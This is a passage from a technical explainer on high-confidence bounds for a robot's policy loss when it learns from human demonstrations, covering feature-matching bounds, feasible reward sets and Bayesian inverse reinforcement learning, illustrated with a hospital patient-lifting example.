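# Value alignment in robot imitation learning: finite-sample guarantees and how they scale to high-dimensional control

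## What a guarantee about a robot's learned values says

Imitation learning methods train a robot from examples of a person doing a task, instead of from a hand-written program or a numerical score for good behaviour. The person, called the demonstrator, steers the robot by hand or by remote control while a computer records the sensor readings and the commands that follow. A learning algorithm then turns the recordings into a rule for acting. This is useful because even experts find it hard to write a good score for a robot's behaviour (Brown, 2025, *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*), while most people can show what they want or pick the better of two attempts.

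Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before using it, the hospital would want to know how far the robot's lifting might fall short of the best possible lifting, by the standards of the nurse who taught it. If the possible shortfall were too large, the robot could ask for more demonstrations until the shortfall came within an allowed margin. This requires a way to bound the shortfall, which no one can observe because nobody wrote down the nurse's standards.

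### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, a model in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. A *state* $s$ holds everything relevant about the moment: the patient's position, the angles of the robot's joints, the tension in the straps. An *action* $a$ is a command to the motors. A *policy* $\pi$ maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A *reward function* $R$ gives each state a number, high for a patient sitting comfortably and low for a jolt to the shoulder. Adding up the rewards along one lift, with later ones counting for less, gives the *discounted return*:

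$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t), \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a jolt with reward −10 lowers the return by 10 if it happens immediately and by 8.1 if it happens two steps later. A policy's expected return, written $V_R^{\pi}$, is the average return over the patient's starting position and the randomness in the physics and the policy.

In reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies $R$ and the robot searches for a policy with a high return. In imitation learning, the robot gets demonstrations instead, and it can use them in two different ways.

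*Behaviour cloning* is ordinary supervised learning. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that the policy gives high probability to whatever the demonstrator did in each recorded state of the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

No reward appears in this formula. If the nurse always pauses halfway through the lift, the robot learns to pause, and nothing in the training separates a pause that protects the patient from a pause to let a colleague pass. (Small copying errors can also carry the robot into states that no nurse ever recorded.)

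*Inverse reinforcement learning* models another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, so that nobody has to specify the reward by hand (Arora and Doshi, 2018). The algorithm looks for a reward function that explains the nurse's actions, then computes a policy that scores well under it. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where a driver balances many wishes and would struggle to say how much each one matters. They treat the expert as maximising a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w^{\top}\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of a state and $w$ their unknown weights. An inferred reward can be used to score a lift from a position that no nurse demonstrated, whereas a record of actions cannot. Inferring it requires an extra assumption about how the nurse's actions depend on her reward.

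Current robot policies come mostly from cloning. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, reviewed 89 works on large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions, and found that supervised fine-tuning on the target robot is the default. One well-known model, $\pi_0$, was trained on about 10,000 hours of data from human operators. *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026) gives the typical training objective for these models, which is the formula above with the state replaced by images and an instruction, and the single action replaced by a short sequence of future actions. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *$\pi_{0.7}$*, write that generalist policies most often learn from demonstrations, but they also trained their own model on failed attempts, on robots acting alone and on videos of people, using labels such as a quality score from 1 to 5 to distinguish good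 episodes from bad ones. Reinforcement learning from deployed robots has also recently become practical at scale. Kadam and Parsa cite a method that more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest of a set of tasks that included folding laundry and making espresso.

Evaluating a cloned policy still requires a reward function, even if the robot never inferred one. Brown and Niekum's bound applies to any policy, including a hand-tuned one.

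### The loss that nobody can measure

Write $R^*$ for the reward function that expresses what the human wants, and $V^*_{R^*}$ for the expected return of the best possible policy under it. The *policy loss* of a robot with policy $\pi$, which many papers call the expected value difference, is

$$\mathrm{EVD}(\pi, R^*) = V^*_{R^*} - V^{\pi}_{R^*}.$$

It is never negative, and it is zero when the robot does as well as anything could. Niekum, in *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, gives the central problem a name, value-aligned imitation learning: find an upper bound on the robot's policy loss that holds with high confidence, without knowing the true reward. In symbols, given demonstrations $D$, the algorithm must produce a number $\varepsilon$ such that

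$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{EVD}(\pi, R^*) \le \varepsilon\right] \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small allowed probability of error, often 0.05.

There is a wrinkle in the choice of comparison. Niekum's slides put the loss as the robot's against the human demonstrator, while Brown and Niekum measure it against the optimal policy for the demonstrator's reward. The two agree when the nurse lifts perfectly. When she doesn't, the loss against the optimum splits into her own shortfall plus the robot's shortfall relative to her:

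$$V^*_{R^*} - V^{\pi}_{R^*} = \left(V^*_{R^*} - V^{\mathrm{demo}}_{R^*}\right) + \left(V^{\mathrm{demo}}_{R^*} - V^{\pi}_{R^*}\right).$$

A robot that exactly copies a tired nurse's behavior has zero loss relative to the nurse but may have a large loss relative to the optimal policy. From here on, "policy loss" means loss relative to the optimal policy, which is the stricter definition.

In this literature, "values" means only a reward function, which is much narrower than the everyday meaning. Brown and Niekum assume a demonstrator who tries, perhaps imperfectly, to maximise the return under one reward $R^*$, with a policy that does not change over time. The formula therefore can't represent both a patient who wants to go slowly and a ward manager who wants the bed free, unless somebody has already decided how to combine their preferences. Nor can it represent a patient who likes a firm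 grip this week and dreads it after surgery. Norms that never came up during the demonstrations are also missing, so if no recorded patient refused to be lifted, the data hold no evidence about what the robot should do when one refuses. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, anything missing from the feature list has zero weight, however much the nurse cares about it. A bound on policy loss can be correct without accounting for any of these omissions.

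### Metric, confidence, assumptions

Niekum's formula for safety in these settings is "Safety = Correctness + Confidence". Correctness means meeting some measure of performance, and confidence means having a guarantee, possibly a probabilistic one, that the measure is met. It helps to add the assumptions as a third part, because the guarantee doesn't hold without them and they are where most of these guarantees fail. For the hospital robot, a complete statement might be that the policy loss (the metric) is at most 0.5 with 95% confidence, provided that the nurse's preference for better actions over worse ones follows a particular mathematical form and that the listed features cover what she cares about.

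In the classical interpretation, the confidence level describes the method rather than the individual robot. If a thousand hospitals each collected their own demonstrations and computed a 95% bound, on average no more than fifty would get a bound that is too low, and no hospital would know whether its own bound was one of them.

A *finite-sample guarantee* holds at the stated confidence for the number of samples actually collected, however few. An *asymptotic* guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data, so it guarantees nothing for a robot that learns from a handful of lifts. Niekum's slides give the bootstrap as an example of a "semi-safe" method. It draws new datasets from the recorded one, with replacement, recomputes the estimate on each, and takes an interval from the spread of the results. The interval becomes correct as the data grow, but with a dozen recordings it may be far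 too narrow, and nothing in the calculation would show this.

The standard tool for getting one is Hoeffding's inequality. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be independent measurements with the same mean $\mu$, each between 0 and $b$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mu \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i \;-\; b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The inequality is useful because it holds for any distribution of measurements within that range. Suppose the nurse watches 100 lifts by the robot and scores each from 0 to 1, and the average score is 0.90. With $\delta = 0.05$ the margin is $\sqrt{\ln 20 / 200} \approx 0.12$, so the true mean score is at least 0.78 with 95% confidence. With 20 lifts the margin grows to 0.27. The margin is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many lifts, and reducing it to 0.01 would take 14,979 lifts.

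The lifts can fail to be independent, for example if all 100 involve the same patient or if the straps wear out along the way. The bigger obstacle for imitation learning is that the calculation needs a score for every lift, and demonstrations come without scores. Researchers have instead applied inequalities of this type to the demonstrator's average features, but this requires a great deal of data. On a simulated navigation task, Brown and Niekum calculated that such a bound needs 23,146 demonstrations to reach the figure that their own method, which relies on a model of the demonstrator, gives from one.

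### Why behaviour does not reveal the reward

Even unlimited demonstrations don't determine $R^*$ exactly, so we can't compute the loss by inferring $R^*$ first. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, one of the oldest papers on the subject, identifies the key issue as the large set of reward functions for which the observed policy is optimal. For example, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the nurse's.

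Some of these ambiguities matter more than others for bounding the loss. One is the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes every policy loss 100 times larger, so a bound on the loss is meaningless until the scale is fixed. Brown and Niekum fix it by requiring the absolute values of the feature weights to sum to 1.

Another ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which replaces the reward $R(s,a,s')$ for state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$ with $R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any bounded function of states. Along any lift, the added terms cancel in pairs except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the lift began. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the policy loss doesn't change and this ambiguity is harmless here.

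What remains is ambiguity about trade-offs, and it does real damage. Suppose that there are only two ways to lift the patient. The slow way puts 1 unit of strain on the patient and takes 4 units of time; the fast way causes 5 units of strain and takes 2 of time. The nurse dislikes strain with weight $a$ and delay with weight $b$, and the weights sum to 1. She demonstrates the slow lift every time. This shows that $a + 4b$ is no greater than $5a + 2b$, which means that $a$ is at least one third. It shows nothing else, and a million further slow lifts would add nothing. Now ask how much the hospital loses if the robot uses the fast lift. The answer is

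$$(5a + 2b) - (a + 4b) = 6a - 2,$$

which is 0.4 if $a = 0.4$, 3.4 if $a = 0.9$, and anywhere between 0 and 4 over the whole range that the demonstrations allow.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward cannot be detected from different kinds of data. They stress that this ambiguity is often harmless, because a robot can use any reward that fits the data and still act optimally if all such rewards have the same optimal policies. This holds in the lifting example, where the slow lift is optimal under every admissible weight. But the ambiguity is harmless only if the robot finds the optimal policy and works in the environment where the demonstrations took place. If its policy is suboptimal, measuring how far it falls short requires knowing the weights.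 If the environment changes, for example to a softer mattress, the learned reward can be essentially unconstrained wherever the new physics differs from the old. Skalse and colleagues prove this for a broad class of data sources, at least when rewards may depend on the state that an action leads to. Their results also apply to the limit of infinite data and leave open how much can be learned from a small dataset.

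### Value at risk

If the reward remains uncertain, so does the policy loss, and a guarantee has to summarise the possible losses in one number. The cautious choice is the maximum, which is 4 for the fast lift. That is the loss if the nurse cares about strain but not at all about time, which may be very unlikely.

*Value at risk*, a measure that comes from finance, is a quantile instead. For a random loss $Z$ and a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

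$$\nu_\alpha(Z) = \inf\{z : \Pr(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\},$$

the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$. An investment with a 0.95 value at risk of $500 loses more than $500 at most 5% of the time.

Suppose ten reward functions fit the nurse's demonstrations equally well, and the fast lift has these losses under them, in ascending order: 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 3.4. Nine of the ten are at most 1.2, so the 0.9 value at risk is 1.2. The 0.8 value at risk is 0.9. The 0.95 value at risk is 3.4, because stopping at 1.2 covers only 90% of the cases. The mean, 0.79, almost completely hides the worst case. The 0.9 value at risk also hides it, since it would still be 1.2 if the largest loss were 4,000 instead of 3.4.

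Usually the ten losses come from only a sample of a much larger set of plausible rewards, which raises the finite-sample question again. The largest of ten random draws reaches the true 0.9 quantile with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, about 65%, and it takes 29 draws to push that above 95%. Brown and Niekum therefore use two separate numbers. The first, $\alpha$, sets how much of the range of plausible rewards the bound must cover, and the second, $1-\delta$, sets the required confidence that sampling has not made the quantile estimate too low. Drawing more rewards takes little computation, so $\delta$ is easy to make small. It is harder to decide which rewards count as plausible and how much weight each should get, since the ten above counted equally only by assumption.

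## Worst-case bounds from matching the demonstrator's behaviour

Early guarantees for imitation learning bounded the robot's shortfall under every reward, so there was no need to decide which rewards were plausible. They did this by making the robot's behaviour resemble the demonstrator's in every respect that the reward could depend on. Abbeel and Ng gave the short algebraic argument in 2004, and textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teach it.

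### From rewards to feature counts

Take the weighted-sum reward $R(s) = w^{\top}\phi(s)$ again, with each feature between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights summing to at most 1. Substituting this into the expected return gives

$$V_R^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t w^{\top}\phi(s_t)\right] = w^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\right] = w^{\top}\mu(\pi).$$

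The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's *feature counts*, the expected discounted total of each feature along a run. The weights come out of the expectation because they are the same at every step. This separates the physics and the robot's behaviour, which are captured in $\mu(\pi)$, from the human's wishes, which are captured in $w$.

Write $\mu_E$ for the demonstrator's feature counts. The robot's shortfall relative to her is

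$$V_R^{\mathrm{demo}} - V_R^{\pi} = w^{\top}\left(\mu_E - \mu(\pi)\right) \le \|w\|_2\,\|\mu_E - \mu(\pi)\|_2 \le \|\mu_E - \mu(\pi)\|_2.$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because the Euclidean length of $w$ never exceeds the sum of its absolute values. So if the robot's feature counts lie within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, its return lies within $\varepsilon$ of hers, whatever the weights are.

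Brown and Niekum tightened this by asking which weights would do the most damage. If the absolute values must sum to 1, the weights are a fixed budget, and each unit spent on a feature adds that feature's gap to the loss. Spreading the budget gives an average of the gaps, which can't exceed the largest one. The worst case therefore puts the whole budget on the feature with the largest gap:

$$\max_{\|w\|_1 = 1} w^{\top}\left(\mu_E - \mu(\pi)\right) = \|\mu_E - \mu(\pi)\|_\infty.$$

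In the lifting example, the fast lift differs from the nurse's slow one by 4 units of strain and 2 of time. The Euclidean length of these gaps is about 4.47, while the largest gap is 4, the same maximum loss as before. (If the weights had Euclidean length 1 instead, as in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 4.47 would be the true worst case. The improvement depends on how one fixes the scale of the reward.)

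These bounds limit how much worse the learner can do than the demonstrator, whom Abbeel and Ng don't require to be optimal. If the demonstrator falls short of the optimum, that shortfall adds to the learner's own loss relative to the optimum, and feature counts don't reveal it.

### Finding a policy that matches

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between guessing a reward and optimising a policy for it.

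1. Pick any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

For $k$ features, the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to $k/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$, times a logarithmic factor. When the algorithm stops, some policy in the collection comes within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator under any given weights, but it may be a different policy for different weights. To get a single policy, Abbeel and Ng mix them: the robot draws one at random before each run, with probabilities chosen so that the average feature counts match. A robot that does half its lifts too fast and the rest too slowly could match the nurse's average lifting time without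 ever lifting as she does. This is harmless if her reward is linear in the features, but otherwise it could be bad for the patient. Alternatively, a designer can inspect the policies and choose one, which requires looking at no more than $k+1$ of them.

The final reward weights may differ from the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends only on matching the demonstrator's behaviour, so it holds even if the demonstrator has terrible values. They recorded two minutes of simulated driving in each of five styles, including one in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, and their algorithm reproduced the character of all five.

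### The cost of estimating the counts

Nobody knows $\mu_E$ exactly. The robot has $m$ demonstrations and averages their discounted feature totals to get an estimate $\hat\mu_E$. Each total lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by $1-\gamma$ brings it into the range from 0 to 1, where the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives, for feature $i$,

$$\Pr\left[(1-\gamma)\,|\hat\mu_{E,i} - \mu_{E,i}| > \tau\right] \le 2e^{-2\tau^2 m}.$$

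The estimate has to be good for all $k$ features at once. The probability that it fails for at least one feature is at most the sum of the separate probabilities (the *union bound*), which is $2k\,e^{-2\tau^2 m}$.

Abbeel and Ng allow half of $\varepsilon$ for this sampling error and half for the algorithm's remaining margin. An error vector with $k$ entries is at most $\sqrt{k}$ times as long as its largest entry, so each feature's error must stay below $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$. Setting $\tau = (1-\gamma)\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$, making the failure probability equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

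$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

This formula includes neither the number of states nor the complexity of the demonstrator's policy. Arora and Doshi, in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), count this as an advantage of the approach. But the approach requires knowing the physics, because the algorithm must compute optimal policies and their feature counts.

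The formula requires far more data than the algorithm needs in practice. One of Abbeel and Ng's tests used a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features and $\gamma = 0.99$, so that no return could exceed 100. The formula requires about 100,000 demonstrations to guarantee a shortfall of at most 10 with 95% confidence. In the experiment, the robot approached the expert's performance with a few demonstrations.

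### Syed and Schapire's bound

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, reduced the dependence on the number of features by working with the largest gap throughout, which avoids the conversion to Euclidean length. Leaving out terms for imperfect optimisation and imperfect features, their requirement is

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{3}(1-\gamma)\right)^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

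Now $k$ appears only inside the logarithm. However, the allowed error is divided by 3 because only a third of it goes to sampling, which makes the leading constant 18, compared with $2k$ in Abbeel and Ng's bound. The new bound therefore requires fewer demonstrations only when there are more than nine features.

One omitted term matters a great deal for value alignment. If the best weighted sum of the listed features differs from the human's true reward by up to $\varepsilon_R$ in some state, the bound grows by $2\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.05 adds 1 to the bound. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon_R$ without knowing the true reward, so in practice people assume it is zero.

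Syed and Schapire also objected that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is two-sided, so the robot does almost as well as the demonstrator but cannot do much better. They recast the problem as a game in which the robot picks a policy and an opponent then picks the weights under which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator. The designer must say beforehand whether each feature is good or bad, so that all weights are non-negative. The robot's return is then at least the demonstrator's plus $v^* - \varepsilon$, where $v^*$ is the value of the game. $v^*$ is never negative, and it is positive if some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature.

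In a driving simulator, Syed and Schapire tested their algorithm and Abbeel and Ng's on a demonstrator who drove slowly, went off the road and hit 2.23 cars per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm copied all of this behaviour. Syed and Schapire's learned to drive at medium speed with no collisions, as it also did without a demonstrator. The good driving came from the signs that the designer had assigned to the features. A designer who doesn't know the signs can include each feature together with its negative, but this forces $v^*$ to zero, and the robot goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

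### The bound on a small grid

Brown and Niekum tried these guarantees on 200 random grid worlds of 9 by 9 cells. Each cell has one of 8 binary features, the discount is 0.9, and a move goes sideways 30% of the time. The demonstrator is optimal, and the robot learns by a variant of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Solving Syed and Schapire's requirement for $\varepsilon$ gives a bound for a fixed number of demonstrations:

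$$\varepsilon = \frac{3}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}}.$$

At 95% confidence, Brown and Niekum report 142.59 with one demonstration, 63.77 with five and 47.53 with nine.

The loss in this world can't exceed 10. A feature that is active at every step has a count of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, and one that is never active has a count of 0, so no gap can be larger than 10. A bound of 47.53 therefore adds nothing to what everyone knew before the first demonstration. Because the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, it first says something when

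$$\frac{142.59}{\sqrt{m}} \le 10, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m \ge 14.259^2 \approx 203.3,$$

which means 204 demonstrations.

The reported values don't quite match the printed formula. With $k = 8$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives a bound of 101.9 for one demonstration and needs 104 demonstrations to fall below 10. Abbeel and Ng's older bound is slightly tighter because there are fewer than nine features. It starts at 96.1 and falls below 10 at 93 demonstrations. Neither bound gives a meaningful guarantee with nine demonstrations.

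Some of this looseness is avoidable. Both formulas predict in advance how closely an algorithm will match the demonstrator, and they reserve part of the error for optimisation. Someone who already has a finished policy can compute its gap to the demonstrations and add only the sampling error:

$$\mathrm{EVD}(\pi, R^*) \le \|\hat\mu_E - \mu(\pi)\|_\infty + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

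This uses the same two steps, Hoeffding's inequality and then the union bound, that *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) applies to long-run averages of features. On the 9 by 9 grid, the second term is 17.0 with one demonstration, below 10 with three, and 5.7 with nine. Reducing it to 0.94 takes 329 demonstrations, compared with 23,146 in Brown and Niekum's calculation, but 329 is still many for a task such as lifting patients. The calculation here also assumes an optimal demonstrator and randomly drawn start positions, whereas Brown and Niekum cycled through nine start positions in order, so their single demonstration covered only one of them.

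They also tested the first term alone, with no allowance for sampling. It stayed above the true loss in all 200 worlds when the robot used a policy learned by Bayesian inference, but sometimes fell below the true loss when they corrupted the policy in randomly chosen cells. The first term is a useful baseline, but without the second term it is not a finite-sample guarantee.

### What feature counts leave out, and why one might accept that

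More data shrinks the sampling error, but it doesn't fix another reason the bound is loose, which is that feature counts record where the demonstrator went and not the alternatives she had. Suppose she takes a long detour around a muddy patch when a short path leads through it. The detour is strong evidence that she dislikes mud, but her feature count for mud would be just as low if there were no mud nearby.

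As a result, the bound covers rewards that her choices make implausible or even impossible. Suppose the hospital example also had a very slow lift, with 1 unit of strain and 9 of time. Its gap to the nurse's lift is 5 units of time, so the worst-case loss is 5, under a reward that depends only on time. But a nurse who cared only about time would have used the fast lift. Her demonstrations showed that strain has a weight of at least one third, so time has a weight of at most two thirds and the loss is at most 3.3.

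This can change which policy looks safest. In a second experiment, Brown and Niekum used one demonstration of collision-free driving with random lane changes and computed the largest feature gap for each of three policies.

| Policy | Collisions | Largest feature gap |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 |

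The only safe policy gets the worst score because it prefers the right lane. The demonstrator spent time in every lane, so this preference produces a large gap between the policy's behaviour and the demonstrator's. Collisions produce a smaller gap because they occupy few time steps, even for a driver who seeks them out. The bound is correct as a worst case, since a person might conceivably care only about lanes, but it doesn't account for the demonstration making that very unlikely.

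There is still a good case for reasoning this way. Syed and Schapire argue that because the weights are unknown, it is appropriate to prepare for the worst ones. The bound relative to the demonstrator needs no prior over rewards and no model of how humans make mistakes. If the nurse is tired, biased or following a hospital rule she thinks is silly, the bound still holds relative to what she did. Brown and Niekum's own bound is about 0.94 from a single demonstration on the same grid, but it needs both a prior and an error model, which have to be justified. When there are few features and demonstrations are easy to collect, a worst-case bound may be practical.

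### The set of rewards consistent with the data

A compromise is to take the worst case only over rewards that explain the demonstrations, as in the lifting example, which excluded a nurse who cares only about time. This requires estimating the whole set of such rewards, called the *feasible reward set*. Metelli and others proposed estimating this set in 2021 for tasks without a time limit. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli worked out how much data this takes for tasks with a fixed number of steps $H$ in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

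The set has an explicit form. A reward makes the demonstrator optimal exactly when, for every state $s$, action $a$ and step $h$,

$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \mathbb{E}\left[V_{h+1}(s')\right] - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{she never takes } a \text{ in } s \text{ at step } h\},$$

where $V$ is a function of the state that is zero after the last step, and $A$ is a non-negative penalty. The first two terms are the harmless potential shaping again, with $V$ in the role of $-\Phi$. The penalty is where the rewards really differ, because the demonstrations show that an action she avoids is no better than hers but don't show how much worse it is.

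Metelli and colleagues ask for an estimated set such that every reward in the true set has a neighbour within $\varepsilon$ in the estimated one, and the reverse. They let the learner query both the physics and the demonstrator in any state it likes, which is more than any hospital would allow. Even so, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, any algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right)$$

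samples in the worst case, and simply sampling everywhere equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. For large problems the requirement grows with the square of the number of states. An arm with seven joints, each divided into ten positions, has ten million states, so $S^2$ alone is $10^{14}$.

They also found that restricting the rewards can make the problem worse. If the reward may depend only on the state, as in Abbeel and Ng, a tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can move the set a long way. In one example, shifting a single transition probability from just above one half to just below it changes which of two outcomes must be better, and the set moves by at least 1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

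Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, used recorded data instead of free querying. They still needed only polynomially many samples, nearly matching their lower bounds, and showed that the learned rewards transfer to a second environment if it is similar enough to the first.

Polynomial growth in $S$ is of little use when the states are camera images. Reinforcement learning theory often removes the dependence on $S$ by assuming a *linear MDP*, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that under this assumption the number of samples from the demonstrator must still grow at least in proportion to $S$, even if she is deterministic and the learner can ask about any state. The explicit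 form above suggests that this is because the set depends on which actions she never takes, and the learner cannot infer her choice in one state with certainty from her choice in another.

They found two ways to remove the growth, both within linear MDPs. If the learner already knows the demonstrator's policy everywhere, the number of exploratory runs depends on $d$ and $H$ but not on $S$. That is a strange thing to assume about a person who has given a dozen demonstrations. The more practical way is to change the question. A feasible set treats a reward under which the nurse is almost optimal just like one under which she is hopeless, since both lie outside it. Lazzati and colleagues instead measure how compatible a reward is with her behaviour by

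$$V_R^* - V_R^{\mathrm{demo}},$$

which is the policy loss that she herself would have if $R$ were her true reward. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, takes a candidate reward and decides whether this loss is small enough, with a sample requirement that doesn't depend on the number of states. With a linear reward, the second term needs only her feature counts at each step, so the method gets back the advantage that Abbeel and Ng had. Without the linear structure, the lower bound again grows with $S^2$.

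Poor features cause a different failure. If no weights on the listed features make the demonstrator's actions best, the feasible set in a linear MDP can shrink to the reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy has zero loss under that reward, so any robot would be judged perfectly safe by a worst case over the set. The compatibility score handles this better because it can still rank rewards that explain the demonstrations imperfectly.

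Later work has mostly confirmed this. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) concludes that sample-efficient inverse reinforcement learning needs stronger structural assumptions than ordinary reinforcement learning as long as the target is the feasible set. It adds that no practical algorithm can output this set, because the set contains infinitely many rewards. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a prior over rewards, lets the robot choose which states to ask about, and bounds the number of questions by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies feasible sets for demonstrators who make mistakes.

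Another way to narrow the set is to watch the demonstrator under different dynamics, which can rule out a reward that explains her lifting on a firm mattress but not on a soft one. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner cycles through the available environments until it has a reliable estimate, then chooses the ones that most reduce its remaining uncertainty. The guarantee covers the learned reward's transfer to any dynamics, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of available environments. In the paper's experiments, choosing environments this way substantially reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

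## Bounds that weigh reward functions by their probability

A feasible set contains every reward function that explains the demonstrations, but doesn't indicate which are more likely. Brown and Niekum instead assign probabilities to reward functions, compute the robot's policy loss under a large sample of them, and report a bound that the loss exceeds for only a few. On small tasks, this gives a useful bound from a single demonstration. The method requires a prior over reward functions and a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions.

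### From demonstrations to a posterior

The probabilities come from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the method in 2007. It starts from a prior $P(R)$, the probability of each reward before anyone has seen a demonstration, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R).$$

The result is the *posterior over rewards*. The factor $P(D \mid R)$, called the likelihood, is the probability that someone with reward $R$ would have acted as the demonstrator did. Let $Q_R^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. Brown and Niekum use

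$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{e^{c\,Q_R^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{c\,Q_R^*(s,b)}},$$

where the sum runs over all the actions available in $s$. This is the *Boltzmann-rational model*: better actions are more probable, but mistakes can happen. The parameter $c$ sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At $c = 0$ she acts at random, and as $c$ grows she almost always picks the best action.

The likelihood depends on how each action compares with its alternatives in the same state, information that feature counts discard. The detour around mud is improbable for someone who doesn't mind mud, so it shifts the posterior, while a choice between equally short paths with no mud nearby leaves it unchanged.

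In the hospital example, treat each lift as one action. The slow lift beats the fast one by $6a - 2$, where $a$ is the nurse's weight on strain, so

$$P(\text{slow} \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c(6a-2)}}.$$

With $c = 100$ this is close to 1 for nearly every $a$ above one third and close to 0 for nearly every $a$ below it. One slow lift therefore restricts the prior to the feasible range and leaves its shape there unchanged. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, the loss from using the fast lift is then uniform between 0 and 4. Its 0.95 value at risk is 3.8, only slightly below the worst case of 4. A single choice between two lifts gives little information, and the method does better when the demonstrator makes choices in many states.

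With $c = 1$, the same data lead to a different conclusion. A nurse with $a = 0.4$ would pick the slow lift 60% of the time and one with $a = 0.9$ would pick it 97% of the time, so one slow lift favours $a = 0.9$ by a factor of 1.6, and ten favour it by a factor of about 122. Under this model, consistent choices imply that a nurse cares a great deal, though a real nurse may just have a habit. Brown and Niekum found a related problem, that the likelihood was sensitive to state-action pairs that occur much more often than others, and they removed duplicate pairs before computing it. Repetition then no longer counts as evidence of how much a person cares, but the result isn't quite the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the original recording.

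### Sampling rewards and sorting losses

The posterior's quantiles have no simple formula with eight features, so Brown and Niekum sample from the posterior by *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a random walk that in the long run visits each region in proportion to its probability.

1. Start from some weight vector whose absolute values sum to 1.
2. Propose a nearby vector on the same surface and solve the planning problem for it, which gives its $Q^*$ values and so its likelihood.
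3. Move there with probability $\min\{1, P(R_{\text{new}}\mid D)/P(R_{\text{old}}\mid D)\}$, and otherwise stay. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
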